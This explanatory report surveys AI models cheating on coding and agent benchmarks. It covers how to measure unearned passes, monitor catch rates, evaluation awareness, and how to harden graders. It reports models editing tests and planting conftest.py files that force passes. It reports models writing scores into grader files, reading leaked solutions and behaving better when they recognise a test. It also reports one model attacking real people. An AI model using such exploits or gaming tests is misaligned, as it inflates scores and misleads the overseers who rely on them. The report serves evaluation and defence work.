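When cheating is rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false, so people need to check them. METR found cheating in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs. A monitor with the error rates that *EvilGenie* quotes from METR would correctly flag about 15 of those 18 runs and wrongly flag about 35 honest ones.

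If people read all the flagged passes and correctly throw out the false alarms, the evaluator only has to adjust for misses. In the example, they would confirm about 75 of the 120 flagged passes, or 7.5% of all passes. Dividing 7.5% by the 80% catch rate gives 9.4%, the same as the earlier estimate apart from rounding.

The catch rate is uncertain, though, because evaluators usually measure it on a small number of cheats. *EvilGenie* reports that GPT-5 caught 10 of 12 cheats. Even if those 12 were a random sample of all cheating, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 52% to 98%. With 7.5% of passes confirmed as cheated, that interval would put the true share between 7.7% and 14.5%.

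### Auditing passes at random

In a random audit, the evaluator picks passes at random and has people read them whether or not anything looks suspicious, so the audit doesn't depend on the monitor.

If a careful review of 100 random passes finds no problems, the share of unearned passes is probably low, but not necessarily zero. If 3% of all passes were unearned, the chance of drawing 100 clean ones at random would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The upper 95% confidence limit on the unearned share is therefore about 3%. For a clean sample of any reasonable size n, the limit is roughly 3/n, so to lower it to 1%, an evaluator has to review about 300 passes and find no problems.

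This assumes that reviewers recognise every unearned pass they read. If they recognise only 80%, the upper limit from 100 clean passes rises to 3.7%. It also assumes that the passes are independent. If the 100 passes are five attempts at each of 20 tasks, and a loophole affects every attempt at a task, the audit is closer to 20 separate checks. The upper limit is then about 14%.

Evaluators can learn more from the same amount of reading by combining the two methods. In the example with 1,000 passes, people would read all 120 that the monitor flagged, plus a random 200 of the 880 it didn't. Suppose they confirm 75 of the flagged passes as cheats and find four cheats among the 200. That 2% rate suggests about 18 cheats among all 880, for a total of 93. Allowing for chance in the sample of 200, the unearned share is probably between 8% and 12%. The sample estimates how many cheats the monitor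 missed on this evaluation, so evaluators don't have to rely on a catch rate measured elsewhere.

A random sample can't include cases missing from the list it is drawn from. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched in July 2026 for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. But the search used to collect those transcripts had missed a set in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic discovered this in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in the missing set.

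Anthropic then ran a new search over about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The fourth incident was not in the original 141,000 transcripts, so reading them more carefully would not have found it.

### Cheats that nobody has found

An evaluator can measure how much cheating a monitor catches only by testing it on examples that someone has already found. Those examples are probably easier to find than the rest, so the measured catch rate is probably too high.

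Suppose half of all cheated passes are obvious and half are subtle. The monitor catches 95% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones, or 62.5% overall. If people notice obvious cheating much more often, 90% of the examples they collect might be obvious, and the monitor would catch 88.5% of those examples. An evaluator who relied on that rate and confirmed cheating in 7.5% of passes would estimate the true share at 8.5%, when it is 12%.

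Adding more examples of the same kind makes the catch rate look more precise but doesn't remove the bias. The problem is worse if the evaluator improves the monitor using the same examples later used to test it. Anthropic's second scan has a similar weakness. It found all four known incidents again, which is encouraging but doesn't show how well it would find an unfamiliar kind of incident.

Researchers can plant shortcuts in a test, as Roth and colleagues did with their puzzles, and then they know every time a model uses one. This gives an accurate catch rate for the shortcuts someone thought of planting. A new model may find others. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that both models passed, Luo and colleagues found 70 where GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and the older GPT-5.1 hadn't, and only one where it was the other way round. A monitor tested on the older model's cheating would have had hardly any examples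 to learn from. (Luo and colleagues did find that their own method could deal with newer kinds of cheating by adding categories, without changing how the judges decide.)

Using several different methods helps because they are less likely to miss the same things. METR's monitor and its search for high scores each caught a case the other missed. Two judging models that read the same transcript with similar instructions are less independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

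### When the model recognises the test

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported on how well AISI can still monitor new models. They call an agent monitorable to the extent that a monitor can catch it doing something undesirable. In AISI's pre-release tests, many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the same findings as a reason to strengthen oversight, since developers can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended.

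According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will cheat less often in the test than in ordinary use.

peralice found a large effect of this kind in Claude Fable 5.2. The test was a honeypot, an environment built to tempt a model into cheating. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a sentence explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1 it hardly moved, from 57% to 53%.

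This was a quick experiment on one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also cheated in only about 10% of runs across a set of honeypots, compared with about 30% for the next-best model, Claude Opus 5.5. It did exploit the grader on an ordinary Terminal-Bench task with known flaws. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and is unusually honest only in environments it can recognise as traps. If so, a model's cheating rate on honeypots is a poor guide to how many of its passes on a normal benchmark involved cheating.

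Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 showed awareness of being tested for alignment in 14% of samples. Samples with more awareness had less deception overall, but this was because the test environments differed from each other. Awareness and deception had no consistent relationship within a single environment, so Apollo Research no longer regards the overall pattern as clear evidence that GPT-5 behaved better because it recognised the test.

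For newer models, Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to try to count the transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes 43% for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. Without this information, a reader can't use the 43% to correct any other number.

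Models can also be wrong about being in a test. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as a simulation. The same applies to cheating, since a model's reasoning that "this is only a test" may be an excuse rather than the reason it cheated. AISI has since introduced live monitoring, so it no longer depends only on checks after the run (AISI, *Building a more secure environment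 for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

### Why detected cheating might fall

If a new model has a lower rate of detected cheating than the last one, it may be cheating less, or the evaluator may be missing more of it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic, the developer, and AISI, the evaluator, disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 after the July incident. The competing explanations are improved training and awareness of being evaluated.

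The way a developer reduces cheating affects which explanation is more likely. If it penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it, training discourages only the cheating that the monitor recognises. The detected rate then falls, and may fall much further than the real rate. METR suggests using the monitor to find the flaw in the scoring code and then fixing the flaw, so that the shortcut no longer works. METR also supports OpenAI's practice of not training against a model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions.

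Detected cheating can fall because the model cheats less or because the monitor misses more of it. If the model behaves honestly because it recognises a test, its capability score is still sound, even if it would cheat more in real work. If it cheats as often as before and the monitor misses the cheating, the score is too high, and the low detected rate makes people trust the score more.

A sealed rerun can help separate these cases. If the model has stopped using shortcuts, blocking them should barely change its score. A large drop would suggest it was still relying on them, unless the seal also removed legitimate help.

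## Designing tests whose passes can be trusted

An evaluator who removes a test's shortcuts in advance has less cheating to look for afterwards. But most restrictions also take away something an honest solver would use, so a stricter test may measure a slightly different skill.

### Keeping the answer away from the model

The easiest precaution is to remove answers from the test environment, including stray solution files and the later part of a project's git history. Deleting later changes hardly makes the test less realistic, because a programmer fixing the bug at the time couldn't have seen them. Cursor's stricter harness also removed the earlier history, which programmers often read to learn why the code is the way it is.

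Blocking the network interferes more with legitimate work. CAISI found that models in its tests most often used the internet to install software. On cybersecurity challenges, they also read documentation and looked up numbers in FactorDB, a public database of factorisations. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline, but lets models install packages and visit an approved list of sites in its cybersecurity tests.

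Suppose breaking a cipher requires the factors of a large number. A model with access to FactorDB only has to realise that it can look them up, while an offline model has to calculate them. A real attacker would have the database, so the offline score could understate the threat.

This also makes it hard to interpret a fall in scores after evaluators block a website. For example, NIST reports that scores dropped by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks.

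Private tasks stop a model from finding or remembering a published answer, but they don't fix a weak verifier. On CAISI's non-public version of CVE-Bench, for example, GPT-4o passed by flooding the server. Private tasks also make it harder for outsiders to find faults in the test. Newly written tasks can be public, but they protect a score only until solutions appear online or in training data.

### Keeping the grader out of reach

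SWE-bench Verified restores its test files before grading, so the edits that CAISI caught models making to those files had no effect. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that restoring the files isn't enough. The test runner automatically loads any file called conftest.py, and the benchmark doesn't delete new files that the agent adds, so a nine-line file with that name can change every test result to a pass. In another benchmark, FrontierSWE, the agent can write a winning score into the file where the grader will later save the real one, and the agent's score counts if the grading script stops early.

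A safer design runs the grader in a separate environment and copies over only the files the task asked for. This can fail a good, honest solution that needs a file nobody expected. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* describes a repair of this kind that accepted all 11 known solutions to a task but did not copy a file that a new honest solution needed.

Held-out tests involve a similar compromise. When Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) hid the tests from models in *ImpossibleBench*, successful cheating fell almost to zero, but scores on ordinary SWE-bench tasks fell too. Tests often depend on details that a bug report leaves open, such as the exact wording of an error message, so a model that can't see the tests has to guess. A score with hidden tests therefore partly measures how well a model guesses what the maintainers wanted.

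Letting models read the tests but not change them brought the honest scores back up and stopped models from passing by editing the tests, which was how Claude Opus 4.1 usually cheated. Models could still write code that fits only the tested cases.

### Writing rules that the evaluator will enforce

A prompt should forbid only what the evaluator would reject. CAISI has replaced its overly broad CVE-Bench rule with one that lets models download and inspect the target's source code but not search for analyses of the vulnerability or code that exploits it. Under the new prompt, a model must also use the specified vulnerability, and crashing the server with a generic attack counts as a failure. CAISI's monitor also raised fewer false alarms when it had the clearer rules.

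If nobody enforces the rules, models that obey them are at a disadvantage. CAISI suggests discarding cheated attempts by hand if they are rare. If they are common, it suggests adding a judging model to the scoring system to fail them automatically. Both choices affect the score, as we saw with METR's time horizons.

### Tests that an honest model cannot pass

Other tests measure cheating directly. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, and had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests to contradict the instructions. In one task, the correct output for a certain input was 2, but the altered test required 3. The prompt told models to follow the instructions, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted them. A model that follows the prompt should score zero, so any pass is a violation of the instructions.

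One kind of alteration changed a single expected value, and the other kept the original test and added a second that contradicted it. On SWE-bench, GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks with the first kind of alteration and 54% of tasks with the second. On LiveCodeBench, it passed only 2.9% of tasks with the first kind.

Some models passed two contradictory tests by editing them, although the prompt forbade it. Others wrote a function that counted its calls and changed its answer on the second, or one that returned an object Python treats as equal to anything.

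To check that the SWE-bench tasks were impossible, Zhong and colleagues ran the original human fix and an empty patch against the altered tests. They dropped the tasks where either one passed, which removed 8.8% of the first kind of task and 3.4% of the second. LiveCodeBench had no standard solutions to check, so it's less certain that its tasks are impossible. When models couldn't see the tests, a few still passed. The conference version of *ImpossibleBench* notes that most of them seemed to be writing code general enough to cope with unexpected tests, which is hard to call cheating.

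Cheating rates depended heavily on the prompt and the harness. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time when told to pass all the tests without modifying them, but only 1% of the time when told to stop and report faulty tests. The same change reduced o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. The prompts made no significant difference to scores on the original tasks.

Models also cheated less when they could stop and ask for human help. In the main experiment, a model that failed the tests got feedback and had to try again, up to ten times. With the option to stop, GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating evidently came from having to retry tests they couldn't pass honestly.

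### Shortcuts planted in ordinary tasks

Most benchmark tasks have honest solutions, so a model's behaviour on impossible ones may not be typical. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) kept the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 unchanged but added a folder called "admin" with the solution and the held-out tests, as if someone had left it there by accident. Software records every time an agent opens one of these files, so nobody has to judge from the transcript whether it did.

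Each model tried each task once under five prompts. The table gives the share of runs in which it opened a planted file:

| Model | No warning | Warned not to use any shortcut | Warned of an information leak | Told to avoid solution and test files | Told not to read the admin folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
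| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the second column the most realistic, because an evaluator can't name a shortcut that nobody has found yet. A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini's rate rose from 47.7% to 59.8%, but this could be chance, since each condition had fewer than 90 runs. Naming the forbidden files worked much better, but the wording still mattered. In one run, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents and reasoned that running the solution might still be allowed.

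The figures from runs without a warning are harder to interpret, because a note in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't explicitly forbid reading them. Some models may not have realised the files were off limits. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 said in its final report that it had read the tests, and offered to redo the task without them.

All the rates are lower bounds on cheating in these environments, because the software monitors only the planted files. An agent that exploits some other flaw in a task counts as honest.

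### Why these rates can't correct an ordinary score

Subtracting the 15.9% in the table from GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ordinary Terminal-Bench would not give its honest score, because the planted folder is in every task. Suppose the model scored 80% on the ordinary benchmark, and only one task in ten had a similar leak. If the model used the leak equally often, about 1.6% of runs would involve it. The leak could then raise the score by at most 1.6 points, so the honest score would be at least 78.4%, rather than about 64%.

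The real effect would probably be smaller still, since a model that opens the solution may have been able to solve the task anyway. The 15.9% is a lower bound on how often the model cheated in the altered test, but not on the unearned share of its passes or on how much they overstate its ability. The problem is worse for impossible tasks, because the model cannot pass them honestly.

Cheating rates also differ widely between tests. Roth and colleagues gave four of their models two other cheating tests. All four cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, but on at most 2% of those in *EvilGenie*. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often in the planted-folder test and least often on *ImpossibleBench*. In Roth and colleagues' earlier game experiments, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution file but exploited planted bugs in 28% of its trials.

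The earlier experiments also produced a "hack-free win rate", the share of games a model won among those where it didn't use a planted shortcut. This is closer to a capability score, but it excludes the games where the model cheated, so it is too high if models cheat mostly on the harder games.

Tests like these are better suited to comparing models or prompts under the same incentive to cheat. They also provide known cases of cheating for testing monitors. On the SWE-bench part of *ImpossibleBench*, monitors caught only 42% to 65% of the cheating.

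### Attacking a test before using it

A benchmark's designers can also look for loopholes before anyone runs it. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to search for them. The agent works out how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks, lists possible flaws, and then writes an attack that gets the highest score it can without doing any of the tasks. The attack must follow the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

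Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack on ten popular benchmarks. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, and found 219 flaws. In one of the cruder ones, the scorer for many tasks in WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, only checks whether the answer contains the right word or number, so an agent could pass many of these tasks by answering with every number from 0 to 999, followed by "yes" and "no".

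Repairing the benchmarks was harder than attacking them. After one round of repairs, the original attacks almost never worked, but when BenchJack attacked again, it still succeeded on most tasks in six of the ten benchmarks. These six tended to have basic design faults, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process. The other four were better designed, and after up to three rounds of repairs, BenchJack's attacks succeeded on fewer than 10% of their tasks. On WebArena and the desktop benchmark OSWorld, its attacks succeeded on none.

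Evaluators also have to make sure repairs don't reject honest solutions. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) use a loop with three roles. A hacker looks for a way to pass without doing the task, a fixer changes the verifier to block it, and a solver tries to do the task honestly. If the solver fails, the loop undoes the repair. Otherwise the hacker attacks the repaired version, and the process repeats.

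Repetition matters because one task can have several loopholes. In one task, agents had to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents passed by installing empty packages with the right names, by running a dummy process, and by replacing the program that reports the resolutions with one that just prints them. Blocking one of these loopholes would still leave the other two open.

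Zhong and colleagues first asked three leading models to hack 1,968 command-line tasks without seeing the verifiers' code, and found that 323 (16%) were exploitable. A later paper on the same data, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, counts the tasks differently and reports 409 of 1,860 (22%). The gap is much larger for Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone, at 15% in the first count and 53% in the second, so these figures are only a rough guide.

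They then ran the loop on KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors. The repairs cut the success rate of attacks based on published exploits from 62% to zero. This result comes from 133 attacks on a single task, but it probably applies to the other tasks in that part of KernelBench, because they share the same verifier.

However, the verifier that came out of the loop rejected every honest solution. To save time, the loop had used one fixed reference solution as its solver instead of a model. That solution didn't use the standard method for loading custom code, so nobody noticed when the fixer blocked that method. The fixer then relaxed two of the defences in response to the failures. After that, the verifier accepted 98% of honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% by Claude Opus 4.7, and still blocked every attack.

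On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, where a model did act as the solver, the gains were smaller. The success rate of attacks based on published exploits fell from 50% to 39%, and that of a stronger model's own attacks fell from 39% to 17%. But the honest pass rate also fell, from 76% to 65%. On one task, the new checks rejected solutions that fixed the program in a different but reasonable way. An evaluator who compared scores before and after these repairs could easily mistake the 11-point drop in honest passes for cheating that the repairs had stopped.

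### Hardening against stronger models

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (October 2026) largely avoids that loss. It moves the verifier into a separate environment, then runs up to 15 rounds of attack and repair. Each repair must pass a review, accept the honest solutions already on file, and let a model solve the task in a new attempt.

The paper asks whether a weaker model can prepare a test for a stronger one. GPT-5.6 Luna, the weaker model, repaired 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. These are the success rates for Claude Opus 5, the most successful of the three stronger attackers:

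| Type of attempt | Original test | Separate verifier | After all repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack using published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the verifier's code visible | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separating the verifier provides most of the protection against published exploits but almost none against an attacker who can read the grading code. Even after all the repairs, such an attacker usually succeeds. This weakness is serious because many public benchmarks publish their grading code, which a model may have seen in training or be able to find online.

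Checking the repairs was essential. When the loop ran without these checks, Opus 5's success on honest attempts dropped to 71.2%.

### Exploitable doesn't mean exploited

One could object that all these attacks came from models that researchers had told to cheat. A benchmark with a loophole in every task can still give accurate scores if the tested models never use the loopholes. CAISI found that successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, although attempts were much more common.

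The objection is right about past scores. To find out whether a loophole affected a published result, someone has to read the transcripts or rerun the test. In some cases it did affect the result. Wang and colleagues cite the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1, whose claimed score on SWE-bench was 81.4%. It got about a quarter of its correct answers by copying fixes from git history. Scale AI's audit found frequent cheating on SWE-Bench Pro but hardly any on MCP Atlas.

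It is less convincing as a reason to leave loopholes open. If evaluators have found every loophole and 16% of tasks are exploitable, shortcuts can raise a score by at most 16 points, but there is no useful limit when nearly every task is exploitable. Newer models may also use loopholes that older ones ignored, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on SWE-Bench Pro.

### Checking that a repair worked

The usual way to check a repair is to replay the recorded exploit, but Luo and colleagues found that the exploit can fail while models can still cheat another way. On one SWE-Bench Pro task, an agent had used git history to read a protected version of the project. The first repair removed that history, and replaying the agent's command no longer worked. But a readable copy of the withheld test remained elsewhere in the environment, and when models tried the task again, a model read it in one of seven attempts.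 After Luo and colleagues deleted the copy, they ran a further round with two models. Neither model reached the protected material in any attempt, and one attempt passed honestly.

They distinguish between closing a route and closing a channel. A route is one way of reaching the answer, such as a particular git command, while a channel includes every way of reaching the same information. Replaying an exploit tests only whether that route is closed, which is also why they blocked the whole network in the robot task from Agents' Last Exam.

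A repair also has to change something the agent encounters. In another SWE-Bench Pro task, a configuration field contained the identifier of the correct fix, but the software running the test ignored that field. Deleting the identifier would have looked like a repair but achieved nothing, because the fix itself was still in the git history.

A few clean attempts don't prove that a channel is closed. If each attempt has a one-in-seven chance of finding a leftover copy, four attempts will all miss it 54% of the time. Getting that below 5% takes 20 attempts. Luo and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the models and the number of attempts they tried, and they have repaired only three tasks in this way.

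Fresh attempts also show whether the task can still be solved. If the repair blocks the shortcut but no model then passes without cheating, Luo and colleagues don't yet consider the task ready for use.

### A checklist for evaluators

Wang and colleagues offer benchmark designers a list of 30 questions. A shorter list, in the order an evaluator would need it, might look like this:

1. Decide what skill the test should measure and which tools a person using that skill would have. Allow those tools, and state any restrictions in the prompt.
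2. Run an agent that does nothing. If it passes any task, fix the scoring first. Kang (2025), in *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken*, reports that such an agent beat OpenAI's o3-mini on τ-bench.
3. Remove answers from the environment, limit the network to what the task needs, and run the grader somewhere the agent can't reach.
4. Have a strong model attack the test, with the grading code visible. Repair what it finds and attack again.
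5. After every repair, check that several different honest solutions still pass.
6. Run the test, and review both the flagged passes and a random sample of the rest.
7. If a model used a shortcut, close every route to the same information and make fresh attempts.
8. Rerun the whole test with the shortcuts closed and everything else unchanged.

The evaluator should publish the original score beside the score from the sealed rerun. If there was no rerun, the evaluator should publish two scores, one counting cheated passes as failures and the other counting them as successes. The evaluator should also report how many passes people reviewed, how the reviewers chose them, and how many turned out to be unearned.

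Evaluators should also report the settings with the score, including the rules in the prompt, the tools, the network access, the number of attempts and the version of the test. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and discovered the difference only by reading transcripts the others had posted.

Published transcripts let outsiders check a score after someone finds a new loophole. When users discovered that agents could read future fixes in SWE-bench's git history, they could search the public logs of leaderboard entries to see how much it had affected the results. An evaluator with private tasks can publish transcripts for a representative sample and keep the rest hidden.
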